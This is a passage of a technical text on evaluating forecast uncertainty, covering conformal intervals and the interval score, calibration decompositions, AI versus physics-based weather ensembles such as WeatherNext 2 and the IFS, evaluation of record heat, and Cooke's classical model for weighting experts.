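In the simplest version, an analyst fits the model to part of the data and then measures its absolute errors on cases it has not seen. With 99 such errors, the 90% interval for a new case extends above and below the model's prediction by the 90th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the interval has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The persistence forecasts at Stateline relied on a similar argument. The guarantee is weaker for series such as epidemics, where conditions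 change between the old cases and the new one.

Because conformal methods share this guarantee, researchers commonly compare them by average interval length and prefer the method with the shortest intervals. This resembles maximising sharpness subject to calibration, but here calibration means only that coverage is correct on average over all cases.

### Too long in easy cases, too short in hard ones

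In the earlier example, forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 in calm hours and 3 in gusty hours. The table compares three sets of intervals centred on the forecast, each covering 90% of outcomes on average.

| Intervals | Length, calm | Length, gusty | Average length | Coverage, calm | Coverage, gusty | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7.69 | 7.69 | 7.69 | 99.99% | 80% | 10.5 |
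| Correct | 3.29 | 9.87 | 6.58 | 90% | 90% | 8.25 |
| Shortest on average | 4.09 | 8.45 | 6.27 | 96% | 84% | 8.58 |

With plenty of data, the simplest conformal method would produce the constant intervals. Average length correctly ranks them last, but it ranks the third set ahead of the correct one. The third set is shorter on average because added length gains more coverage in calm hours than in gusty ones. At the ends of the correct intervals, outcomes are three times as dense in calm hours, so lengthening the calm intervals slightly gains three times the coverage lost by shortening the gusty intervals by the same amount. The interval score, which is the length plus a penalty for outcomes outside the interval, ranks the correct intervals first.

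Computing coverage separately for short and long intervals, as suggested for Stateline, would expose the fault. This tests conditional calibration, which requires correct coverage within groups of cases as well as overall. Cases can also be grouped by place, period or range of an input variable.

A forecaster can shorten intervals even without knowing which cases are easy. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, give the example of two doctors, Alice and Bob, who estimate recovery times. In past data, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice gives every patient an interval of 0 to 4 years. Bob gives a random three quarters of patients an interval of 0 to 5 years and tells the others that they will recover immediately. Both doctors cover 60% of outcomes, but Bob's intervals average only 3.75 years.

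Min and colleagues tried the same trick on simulated data whose errors had two peaks. They gave 4% of cases an interval of zero length and raised the coverage of the others to compensate. Average length fell from 21.9 to 21.3, while overall coverage stayed at about 80%. They present the trick as a warning, and suggest also reporting how much the interval for a single case varies when the method is run again. The interval score would penalise Bob's strategy directly. At the 60% level, a miss adds five times its distance from the interval to the score, so for a patient who recovers after two years, Alice's interval scores 4 and Bob's zero-length interval scores 10.

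### Trading coverage against length

In practice, prediction intervals rarely have exactly the target coverage, so an evaluator may have to choose between a shorter interval and one with better coverage. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) examined this choice in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, for an evaluator who knows the target coverage but not which quantiles the forecasters used as endpoints. They concluded that the problem is difficult and "perhaps unsolvable".

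If two forecasters have correct coverage and their misses are independent over time, the usual advice is to prefer the one with shorter intervals. Askanazi and colleagues derived this rule from a game in which an adversary can impose an unlimited penalty for insufficient coverage. Under the rule, a 90% interval that covers 89% of outcomes is infinitely bad, so the rule cannot rank two forecasters whose coverage is slightly too low.

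A limited penalty creates a different problem. Suppose the loss is λ times the interval's length, minus 1 if the interval contains the outcome. If outcomes follow N(0, σ²), the correct 90% interval has an expected loss of 3.29λσ − 0.9. An interval that contains only the value 0 has an expected loss of 0. With λ = 0.1, this useless interval has the lower expected loss whenever σ exceeds 2.74. This is known as Casella's paradox. A smaller λ only raises this threshold, and a suitable value depends on the distribution of outcomes, which the evaluator doesn't know.

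The interval score avoids the paradox, but it is designed for central intervals, which leave equal probabilities above and below. Askanazi and colleagues show that it can rank the shortest interval with correct coverage below a longer interval that covers too little. In their example, the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and is most likely to be near 0. The shortest 75% interval starts at 0, has a length of 0.13 and covers exactly 75% of outcomes. Moving the ends of the central interval upwards gives an interval that has a length of 0.19 and covers only 70%, yet its interval score is better, at 0.26 against 0.29.

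They therefore recommend asking for full distributions, which proper scores can compare. A less drastic solution is to tell forecasters in advance to report central intervals. Many conformal methods would still have difficulty with this, because they guarantee only total coverage and can miss more often on one side than on the other.

### Uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration

The interval score gives a better ranking than length, but it does not show why one method beats another. In *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, Allen, Burnello and Ziegel split it into three parts:

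expected interval score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

- Uncertainty is the expected score of the best constant interval. For 90% intervals, this runs from the 5% point to the 95% point of all the outcomes. It is the same for every forecaster.
- Discrimination is the improvement on that score after recalibration, which replaces each interval with the correct one given the information in the original interval.
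- Miscalibration is the amount by which the original intervals score worse than the recalibrated ones.

Discrimination and miscalibration cannot be negative. Miscalibration is zero if the intervals are auto-calibrated, meaning that of the outcomes that follow any particular interval, 5% fall below it and 5% above it. In Bröcker's general result for proper scores, the average entropy of the outcomes corresponds to uncertainty minus discrimination.

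Sanders (1963) and Murphy (1973) first proposed such splits for squared error. DeGroot and Fienberg, and later Bröcker, extended them to other scores, and Bentzien and Friederichs (2014) applied the idea to forecasts of single quantiles. Early methods estimated the parts by sorting forecasts into bins, so the results could change with the choice of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for yes/no events that instead uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes.

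Suppose a forecaster gives four events probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and only the second and fourth occur, so the outcomes are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The outcome falls from the second event to the third although the forecast probability rises, so isotonic regression replaces both outcomes with their average, and the recalibrated probabilities become 0, ½, ½ and 1. The average Brier score is 0.21 for the original forecasts, 0.125 for the recalibrated ones and 0.25 for a constant forecast of ½. Uncertainty is therefore 0.25, discrimination is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125, and miscalibration is 0.21 − 0.125 = 0.085. With only four cases, the regression mostly fits noise, so a real evaluation needs many more.

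The split can show which forecaster would benefit from recalibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues applied it to daily solar flare forecasts, for which the uncertainty was 0.211.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Discrimination | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.052 | 0.034 |

The Korean forecasts had the better score, but the Dublin forecasts distinguished better between days with and without flares. Perfect recalibration would have improved the Dublin score to about 0.16 and the Korean score only to about 0.18.

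### Recalibrating intervals

A machine-learning model rarely produces the same interval twice, so each interval usually has only one outcome. Allen and colleagues therefore link different intervals by assuming that higher intervals go with higher outcomes, where one interval is higher than another if neither of its ends is lower. Isotonic distributional regression then applies the pooling step at every threshold, with the yes/no event being whether the outcome lies above that threshold. This gives a distribution for each case, and its 5% and 95% points form the recalibrated interval.

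The method requires roughly 500 or more cases, an approximately increasing relationship between intervals and outcomes, and intervals that are mostly ordered. If one interval lies strictly inside another, neither is higher, so the regression cannot pool them. If no two intervals were ordered, the regression would fit every outcome exactly. The recalibrated intervals would then score 0, which would greatly overstate both discrimination and miscalibration.

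### Equal lengths, different scores

Allen and colleagues tested the split on the 2007 simulation, using 90% intervals from 1,000 rounds.

| Forecaster | Length | Coverage | Interval score | Length after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | 88% | 4.23 | 3.29 |
| Unfocused | 3.68 | 89% | 4.56 | 3.57 |
| Climatological | 4.65 | 91% | 5.92 | 4.56 |
| Mean-biased | 3.29 | 73% | 6.55 | 3.86 |
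| Sign-biased | 3.29 | 56% | 14.55 | 4.56 |

As with the CRPS, intervals of equal length have very different scores, and the climatological intervals score better than both biased sets even though they are longer. The climatological forecaster has zero discrimination and zero miscalibration, so its score of 5.92 equals the uncertainty. The ideal forecaster's advantage over it comes entirely from discrimination. The mean-biased forecaster also has some discrimination, but its miscalibration exceeds its discrimination, so it scores worse than the climatological forecaster.

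The sign-biased forecaster shows a limitation of the method. Its intervals move in the opposite direction to the outcomes, so isotonic regression cannot use their order, and its discrimination is zero. Its miscalibration is therefore about 14.55 − 5.92 = 8.6. But reversing the sign would make its forecasts ideal. Allen and colleagues consider such a reversal unlikely in practice.

### Discrimination and sharpness

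Sharpness depends only on the length of the intervals, whereas discrimination depends on how informative the changes between intervals are about the outcomes. The next table gives expected values for four kinds of 90% interval in the same simulation, where the uncertainty is 5.83.

| Intervals | Length | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | 1.71 | 0 | 4.13 |
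| Ideal, but twice as long | 6.58 | 1.71 | 2.46 | 6.58 |
| Climatological | 4.65 | 0 | 0 | 5.83 |
| Always −0.82 to 0.82 | 1.64 | 0 | 5.64 | 11.48 |

The last set is the sharpest but has no discrimination, because its interval never changes. Changing the length of that interval could not make it better than the climatological one. The second set is the least sharp but has as much discrimination as the ideal set, because its centre still follows μ. Halving the length of its intervals would make it ideal.

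The two properties are more closely related when forecasts are calibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that the sharper of two calibrated yes/no forecasts is also better under proper scores. Allen and colleagues say the same of auto-calibrated intervals, but average length can still be misleading. In the earlier example of an outcome that is 1 on 4% of days, the better-informed forecaster has longer intervals on average but a better expected interval score (0.5 against 0.8).

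### Eight methods on three datasets

Allen and colleagues also compared eight methods for producing 90% intervals. Three apply simple conformal prediction to ridge regression (a linear model), random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks. Three "local" versions scale the intervals by how hard each case appears to predict. Another neural network predicts the two endpoints directly, and the last method, conformalised quantile regression (CQR), adds a conformal correction to such a network.

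The first dataset, STAR, comes from a study of school achievement in Tennessee and has 433 test cases. The second covers bicycle sharing in Washington, D.C., and has 2,178 test cases. The third covers the number of comments on Facebook posts and has 8,190. Coverage was between 87% and 91% for every method on every dataset. Interval lengths and scores are comparable only within a dataset.

| Method | STAR: length | STAR: score | Bicycles: length | Bicycles: score | Facebook: length | Facebook: score |
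|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.17 | 0.22 | 2.21 | 3.30 | 3.72 | 12.59 |
| Local ridge | 0.19 | 0.23 | 2.18 | 2.99 | 3.46 | 8.41 |
| Random forest | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 1.19 | 1.87 | 9.26 |
| Local random forest | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 1.16 | 1.62 | 7.56 |
| Neural network | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 2.34 | 11.52 |
| Local neural network | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 1.78 | 8.39 |
| CQR network | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.11 | 6.17 |
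| Quantile network | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1.57 | 4.34 |

On the bicycle data, the CQR network and the quantile network had the same average interval length and the same coverage, 90%, but the quantile network's score was 15% better. On the Facebook data, the CQR intervals were by far the shortest, but the quantile network again had the better score. Its coverage was 89%, compared with 90% for CQR, but its misses were about half as large on average. The quantile network is the only one of the eight methods without a conformal guarantee.

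On the STAR data, miscalibration exceeded discrimination for most methods, so they scored worse than the best constant interval. This holds even with 433 cases rather than the recommended 500, because miscalibration minus discrimination equals the score minus the uncertainty, and neither the score nor the uncertainty depends on isotonic regression. The constant interval has a small advantage because its endpoints come from the test outcomes. Allen and colleagues attribute the poor results to the small amount of training data, which favoured simple ridge regression over the neural networks.

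On the two larger datasets, most methods other than ridge regression had similar discrimination, and the CQR and quantile networks scored best mainly because they were better calibrated. The evidence for this explanation is weaker on the Facebook data, where only about 60% of the pairs of intervals from these two networks were ordered. This makes the estimates of their discrimination and miscalibration less reliable than their scores. Many posts also received no comments, so the lower end of an interval was often exactly zero, and a one-sided interval would have suited the problem better.

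### Tabular foundation models

Some newer models, such as the tabular foundation models TabPFN and TabICLv2, produce a full distribution without a conformal step. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on many tables. It takes a new table of examples as input and predicts the missing values without further training. TabPFN outputs probabilities for a set of bins, and TabICLv2 outputs quantiles.

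*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compared 51 models and variants on 101 datasets. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used the errors of point predictions. In the results from September 2026, EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3 had the best average ranks by CRPS, 8.72 and 8.73. The leading foundation models were significantly better than conventional decision-tree baselines. The benchmark allowed at most 2,400 training cases per test. Landsgesell and colleagues note that this limit may slightly favour the foundation models, because the conventional methods benefit more from large datasets.

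Adding a conformal step to TabICLv2 did not improve the interval score or the other proper scores, and it did not necessarily bring coverage closer to the target. TabICLv2 is trained to minimise an approximation to the CRPS, so its intervals already reflect differences between easy and hard cases. A correction aimed at average coverage can disturb those differences.

*ScoringBench* reports two measures of spread alongside the scores. Its "sharpness" is the average standard deviation of the forecasts, so larger values mean less sharp forecasts. Its "dispersion" is the standard deviation of the forecasts' standard deviations across cases. In the example of calm and gusty hours, dispersion is 0 for a forecaster who always issues a standard deviation of 2 and about 1 for one who correctly issues 1 and 3. Landsgesell and colleagues warn that high dispersion is desirable only if some cases are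 harder to predict than others.

When coverage is averaged over many datasets, errors in opposite directions can cancel. A model whose 90% intervals cover 85% of outcomes on one dataset and 95% on another has an average coverage of 90%, although it misses the target on both. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) therefore averages the absolute coverage errors.

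In the same study, Landsgesell and colleagues gave TabPFN further training with different proper scores. One family of scores generalises the CRPS by raising each distance in its formula to a power β between 0 and 2, with β = 1 giving the CRPS. Higher powers give large errors more weight. A model trained with a particular β often did not rank best under that β. The version trained with β = 0.5 was among the best across the whole range of β, including under scores that other versions had been trained to minimise. The researchers suggest that the amount of training and the model's settings may interact with the score, though their experiments do not separate these causes. They recommend choosing the evaluation score to suit the decision and treating the training score as a setting to tune.

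## AI and physics-based weather ensembles

Some of the newest weather models are, like TabICLv2, neural networks trained on a version of the CRPS. They compete with physics-based ensembles such as the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The IFS solves the equations of atmospheric motion from 50 slightly different starting states. An AI model instead learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere develops, and random variation in its starting state or calculations produces the different ensemble members. ECMWF has run an AI ensemble, AIFS-CRPS, alongside the IFS since July 2025. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that AIFS-CRPS is ten times as fast as the IFS and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

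### Spread, error and rank

An observation can take any of 51 ranks among 50 ensemble members. If the members and the observation come from the same distribution, each rank has a probability of 1/51, and the range from the lowest to the highest member contains the observation 96.1% of the time (49/51). If too many observations fall outside this range, the rank histogram is U-shaped.

Evaluators often compare spread with error by dividing the ensemble's standard deviation by the root mean squared error of its mean. For an ideal ensemble of M members, the squared error averages (1 + 1/M) times the ensemble variance, so the ratio is 0.99 with 50 members. Evaluators usually correct for this small difference from 1. A ratio below 1 means the spread is too small for the errors, and a ratio above 1 means it is too large.

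Dirkson and Buehner pointed out that bias lowers the ratio of spread to error even when the spread is right. For example, if an ensemble's temperature forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 K, the random errors of the ensemble mean do too, and the mean is 1.5 K too warm on average, the ratio is 2/√(2² + 1.5²), or 0.8.

This bias would make a rank histogram slope, unless opposite biases at different places combined to produce a U shape. This can happen in global evaluations because they pool thousands of places. Long-range forecasters usually remove such biases first by comparing forecast anomalies with observed anomalies, each relative to its own climatology, as *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) describes.

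A ratio of 1 does not mean that spread predicts the error on a particular day. *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* (Whitaker and Loughe, 1998) points out that spread and error need not be highly correlated even in a perfect ensemble. A wide forecast can still have a small error by chance. Spread is most informative when it is unusually large or small, so evaluators sometimes calculate the ratio separately for cases with similar spread.

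### Wind speed at weather stations

Kocsis and Baran compared IFS and AIFS-CRPS forecasts of wind speed 10 metres above the ground, one to 15 days ahead. They used 50 members from each system and observations from 9,246 weather stations between 13 September and 30 November 2025.

The raw AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse than the raw IFS's. Both ensembles scored worse than a climatological forecast made from the latest 50 observations at each station. Both also had strongly U-shaped rank histograms, and the 96.1% intervals had lower coverage for the AI ensemble than for the IFS.

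Kocsis and Baran then corrected both ensembles with two statistical methods, using the previous 60 days of forecasts and observations. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) issues a normal distribution truncated at zero, with parameters

μ = a + b²m and σ² = c² + d²S²,

where m and S² are the ensemble mean and variance. The coefficients, which minimise the CRPS at each station, correct the centre and the width together. Quantile regression estimates 50 quantiles without assuming a particular distribution. The table gives the difference between the AI ensemble's CRPS and that of the IFS after the same treatment.

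| Treatment | One day ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% worse | 3.7% worse |
| EMOS | 2.7% worse | 0.1% better |
| Quantile regression | 2.8% worse | Equal |

Most of the difference between the raw ensembles at ten days was therefore correctable. Part of the difference may come from resolution, since grid points are about 9 km apart in the IFS and 30 km in the AI model. The ranking also varied by station. One day ahead, the raw ensembles differed significantly at 64% of stations, and the IFS was better at only 55% of those. In an earlier ECMWF evaluation, which covered a different period and set of stations, the AI ensemble performed better in the tropics and most of the Northern Hemisphere.

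Interval width helps to explain the U-shaped histograms. After day 10, the raw IFS intervals were wider on average than the climatological ones, which had almost perfect coverage, yet correction improved calibration while making the raw intervals narrower. A general lack of spread therefore cannot explain the raw forecasts' poorer calibration. The centres of the intervals were probably wrong in different directions at different stations, for example because local hills or buildings make the wind at a station differ from the wind at the nearest grid point.

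After correction, the two systems had almost identical rank histograms and coverage. The IFS intervals were only slightly narrower at short lead times.

### Record-breaking heat

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (October 2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared two Google systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the IFS and reported that the AI systems forecast temperature clearly better. WeatherGen is the operational version of GenCast, a diffusion model that turns random noise into possible weather states. Google trained WeatherNext 2 on the CRPS.

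The forecasts covered all land areas in 2022, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. The main reference was HRES-fc0, which combines observations with a weather model to give the starting state of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for the same grid cell, month and hour in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. The comparison also included an EMOS version of the IFS, fitted separately for each grid cell using forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

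Improvements in the table are relative to the raw IFS. The first three columns of figures are for 72 hours ahead, and the last covers all lead times. The Brier score assesses the forecast probability of a record.

| Forecast | CRPS improvement | Brier score improvement for records | Observed records divided by forecast records | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
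| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | About 0.95 | 11–21% |
| IFS with EMOS | 14% | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| Raw IFS | – | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |

Both AI systems beat the raw IFS at every lead time. They also beat the EMOS version on records, with WeatherNext 2 ahead by the wider margin. Results were similar for the threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only the part of the CRPS integral above the record and so also reflects how hot it became. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%.

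Overall calibration does not guarantee reliable probabilities for extremes, so the researchers also checked tail calibration, which has two conditions. Records must occur as often as the forecasts imply, and their severity must follow the part of the forecast distribution above the record. For a record t and an outcome y above it, the second check uses the conditional PIT value

[F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)],

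which should be uniform over many records. For example, if the forecast is N(41, 1) in degrees Celsius, the old record is 40 and the temperature reaches 43, the conditional PIT value is 0.97. The conditional PIT values of both AI systems were close to uniform.

These checks show opposite faults in the physics-based forecasts. About 48% more records occurred than the raw IFS predicted. EMOS overcorrected, and the number of records that occurred was only 72% of what it predicted. EMOS missed as few records as the AI systems, but partly because it gave too much probability to records in general.

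### A better score with worse calibration

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues warn that a forecast can become sharp enough to score better even though its calibration gets worse. Narrowing an auto-calibrated forecast cannot improve its expected score, so the better score has to come from additional information, which can outweigh the penalty for miscalibration.

The noisily informed forecaster issues N(m, 1), treating a noisy measurement m of μ as exact. If the measurement error has variance 0.25, the expected CRPS is 0.63, 21% better than that of the perfectly calibrated climatological forecaster, but the 90% intervals cover only 86% of outcomes. The forecaster also gives outcomes above 3 an average probability of 2.3%, although only 1.7% of outcomes are that high.

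Training on a proper score can produce the same compromise when a model cannot represent the true distribution. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) mixed two imperfect forecasts, one calibrated overall and the other only in the upper tail. The mixture with the best logarithmic score was calibrated neither overall nor in the upper tail. It scored 1.52, compared with 1.53 and 1.58 for its components.

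They also trained EMOS on the CRPS to forecast wind speed at 124 British stations. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, but their tails were too light above 12.5 m/s. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration reduced it by 65%, but increased overall miscalibration by 187% and worsened the CRPS by about 5%. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS to the training score instead reduced tail miscalibration by 45% and worsened the CRPS by only 0.1%, although overall miscalibration rose by 14%.

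When verified against HRES-fc0, WeatherNext 2 had both a better score and better calibration than the raw IFS. The main results therefore do not show that it improved its score by issuing forecasts that were too narrow. This was a concern because the CRPS penalizes narrow forecasts only lightly, as Buchweitz and colleagues also found in temperature data.

WeatherNext 2 probably gained most of its advantage over the IFS from more accurately centred distributions rather than much narrower ones. The IFS had a spread–error ratio of 0.65–0.7 at short lead times and about 0.88 at 120 hours. If the ratio was 0.8 at 72 hours and errors were roughly normal, the 25% improvement in CRPS implies that the spread of WeatherNext 2 was only about 5% smaller than that of the IFS.

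The wind comparison shows the trade-off more clearly. EMOS had a better CRPS than quantile regression up to day 7, and the difference was significant for the first few days, but quantile regression had flatter rank histograms and better coverage. Kocsis and Baran had enough data to fit EMOS to each station separately, whereas they fitted quantile regression to groups of stations. The benefit of fitting EMOS locally could have outweighed its poorer calibration in the CRPS.

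### Judging only the extremes

If evaluators score only the cases where an extreme such as a heatwave occurred, a forecaster who always predicts extremes is never penalized for false alarms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem with a simulation in which μ follows N(0, 1/3) and the outcome follows N(μ, 2/3). The ideal forecaster issues the true distribution, N(μ, 2/3), and the "extremist" always adds 2.5 to its mean.

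| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Climatological, N(0, 1) | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist wins in the middle column because very high outcomes usually include a large unpredictable error. When the outcome is 2, the ideal forecaster's mean averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. Choosing cases by their outcomes therefore makes even an ideal forecast look too mild. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same bias in forecasts of retail demand.

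Wessel, Spuler and colleagues avoid this in their main scores by fixing the record thresholds from past data and averaging over every case, whether or not a record occurred, so the threshold-weighted CRPS also penalises false alarms. In the example with a record of 40 degrees and a forecast of N(41, 1), the score is 1.45 if the temperature reaches 43 and 0.60 if it stays below 40.

The count of records above every ensemble member selects cases by outcome, so it needs careful interpretation. Even an ideal ensemble misses far more than 1 in 51 of these cases. For example, if 50 members are drawn from the climatological distribution, which is calibrated, about 79% of the hottest 1% of days lie above all of them. The difference between the IFS and the AI systems is informative only alongside the other checks, because EMOS had a similarly low miss rate but predicted too many records.

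The choice of cases also helps explain why earlier work favoured physics-based models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared single-valued forecasts from three AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The physics-based model generally had the smallest squared error on observed records. It missed 47% of heat records, while Aurora, one of the AI models, missed 73%. But the physics-based model predicted 1.52 times as many records as occurred, compared with 0.38 times as many for Aurora.

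An AI model trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than many of them. Averaged over all cases, a squared-error score that gives weight only to values beyond the record generally favoured the AI models at longer lead times. That score is not neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. When Biegert and colleagues separated discrimination from miscalibration, they found that the models contained similar information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated a different set of models in the same way before scoring them, and two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative in most settings.

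Even a score that covers all cases can improve without better forecasts of the records. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested WeatherNext 2 and three other AI ensembles over land in 2022, using ERA5 as the reference. For forecasts two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a threshold-weighted CRPS for heat records 21% better than that of the IFS, but about 99% of the improvement came from cases without a record. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it doesn't make forecasts more accurate when a record occurs. For cold temperatures far beyond the old record, however, all four AI systems also scored better than the IFS in cases where the extreme occurred.

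### Local bias and the choice of reference

Beyond the CRPS ranking, the diagnostics are most useful for showing how much of a difference in score might come from local bias. At 72 hours, EMOS removed 14 percentage points of the 25% gap between the raw IFS and WeatherNext 2, using only past errors and the IFS's own forecasts. If the spread–error ratio of 0.8, which is an assumed value, came only from too little spread, correcting it would improve the CRPS by only about 1%, because the score is not very sensitive to spread. If the same ratio came from bias, removing the bias would improve the CRPS by about 22%. The size of the actual improvement suggests that EMOS helped mainly by correcting the centres of the forecast distributions. The PIT histograms also suggest a bias, because observations were above all IFS members far more often than below them.

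The choice of reference data can create a similar bias. Averaged over 2022, HRES-fc0 was cooler than ERA5 in much of the tropics and warmer in parts of the Arctic, and the two also differed over mountains. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen seemed well calibrated against HRES-fc0 but appeared to have far too little spread against ERA5. The forecasts were the same in both comparisons, but a local difference between the references increases the error without changing the spread. Because both models still had a somewhat better CRPS than the IFS against ERA5, this effect could be mistaken for the trade between score and calibration that the researchers warned about.

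Rankings can change for the same reason. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that all four AI ensembles had a better temperature CRPS than the IFS when scored against ERA5. Against HRES-fc0, the three trained only on ERA5 were 43–61% worse than the IFS two days ahead, while WeatherNext 2, which Google had fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, was 31% better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues counted 622,799 record cases in the ERA5 reference and 795,818 in the HRES-fc0 reference, but only 317,268 were records in both. When scored against ERA5, the IFS had a better Brier score for records than either operational AI system at 72 hours, but a worse one at 84 hours. The station results make it unlikely that the AI advantage came only from matching HRES-fc0, although both references use data from those stations.

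## Expert judgement with percentile ranges

Weather centres can check their ensembles against thousands of observations, but an analyst who consults volcanologists about a possible eruption may have only ten relevant facts to test them on. Roger Cooke developed the classical model for such cases and described it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and food-borne disease. Experts first answer calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst then uses their scores as weights to combine their forecasts on the questions that matter. The classical model multiplies a measure of width into the score itself, whereas the evaluations in earlier sections mostly reported width beside a score.

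For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, and so a median and a 90% range.

### Statistical accuracy

The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, outcomes fall into these bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). For N questions, let s₁, …, s₄ be the observed shares. The model measures the mismatch as

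2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

The mismatch is 0 when the shares match exactly. With many independent questions and correct probabilities, it follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Statistical accuracy is the p-value of the observed mismatch, so higher is better.

With ten questions, the outcomes cannot match the probabilities exactly, because 5% of ten is half an outcome. Hanea and Nane (2021) note in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the best possible result is 1, 4, 4 and 1 outcomes in the four bins, with an accuracy of 0.83. An expert whose ranges are too narrow might get 3, 2, 2 and 3, with an accuracy of 0.002.

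Ranges that are too wide lower the accuracy score much less than ranges that are too narrow. Suppose an expert answers ten questions with ranges wide enough to contain every outcome, and five outcomes fall on each side of the median. The expert's accuracy is still 0.55, and with the same pattern it would fall below 0.05 only after about 38 questions. The model therefore needs a second measure to penalise vague answers.

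### Information

The information score compares the expert's distribution with a background distribution, usually a uniform one. If bin k takes up a share rₖ of the background range, then

information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

averaged over the questions. This is a relative entropy. On a uniform background, it equals the logarithm of the range's length minus the entropy of the expert's distribution, with probability spread evenly inside each bin. Unlike entropy alone, it does not depend on the units, so an analyst can average it over questions about metres and euros.

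Suppose the answers to ten questions are 3, 41, 44, 46, 49, 51, 54, 56, 59 and 97%, and the background is uniform from 0 to 100%. Each of four experts uses one set of percentiles for all ten questions.

| Percentiles | Outcomes in the four bins | Accuracy | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 50, 95 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 32% |
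| 40, 50, 60 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 67% |
| 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0.2% |

The first expert's bins take up 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the range. These shares equal the bins' probabilities, so every logarithm is zero and the expert gets no weight, however accurate the percentiles are. The third expert's bins take up 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%, so the information is 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.4) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.1), or 1.15. In this example, halving the 90% range adds about 0.6 to the information each time.

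The information score depends on how the probability is spread within an interval as well as on the interval's width. Hanea and Nane point out that the percentiles 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, although their 90% range is three times as wide as the third expert's, because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

Information also differs from discrimination. None of the four experts distinguishes one question from another, so the third expert earns a high score only for knowing that most of the answers lie near 50.

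### The product and the cutoff

An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy × information if accuracy reaches a cutoff α, and zero otherwise. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability densities. The analyst scores this combination as if it were another expert and normally chooses the α that gives the combination the highest accuracy × information. That often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

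Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that information typically varies about threefold between the experts in a study, while accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. The product of the two therefore depends mostly on accuracy, and an expert can rarely make up for poor accuracy with narrow ranges. The effect is close to maximising sharpness subject to calibration. But when two experts both have acceptable accuracy, the less accurate one can still score higher by being more informative.

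### Experts in 49 studies

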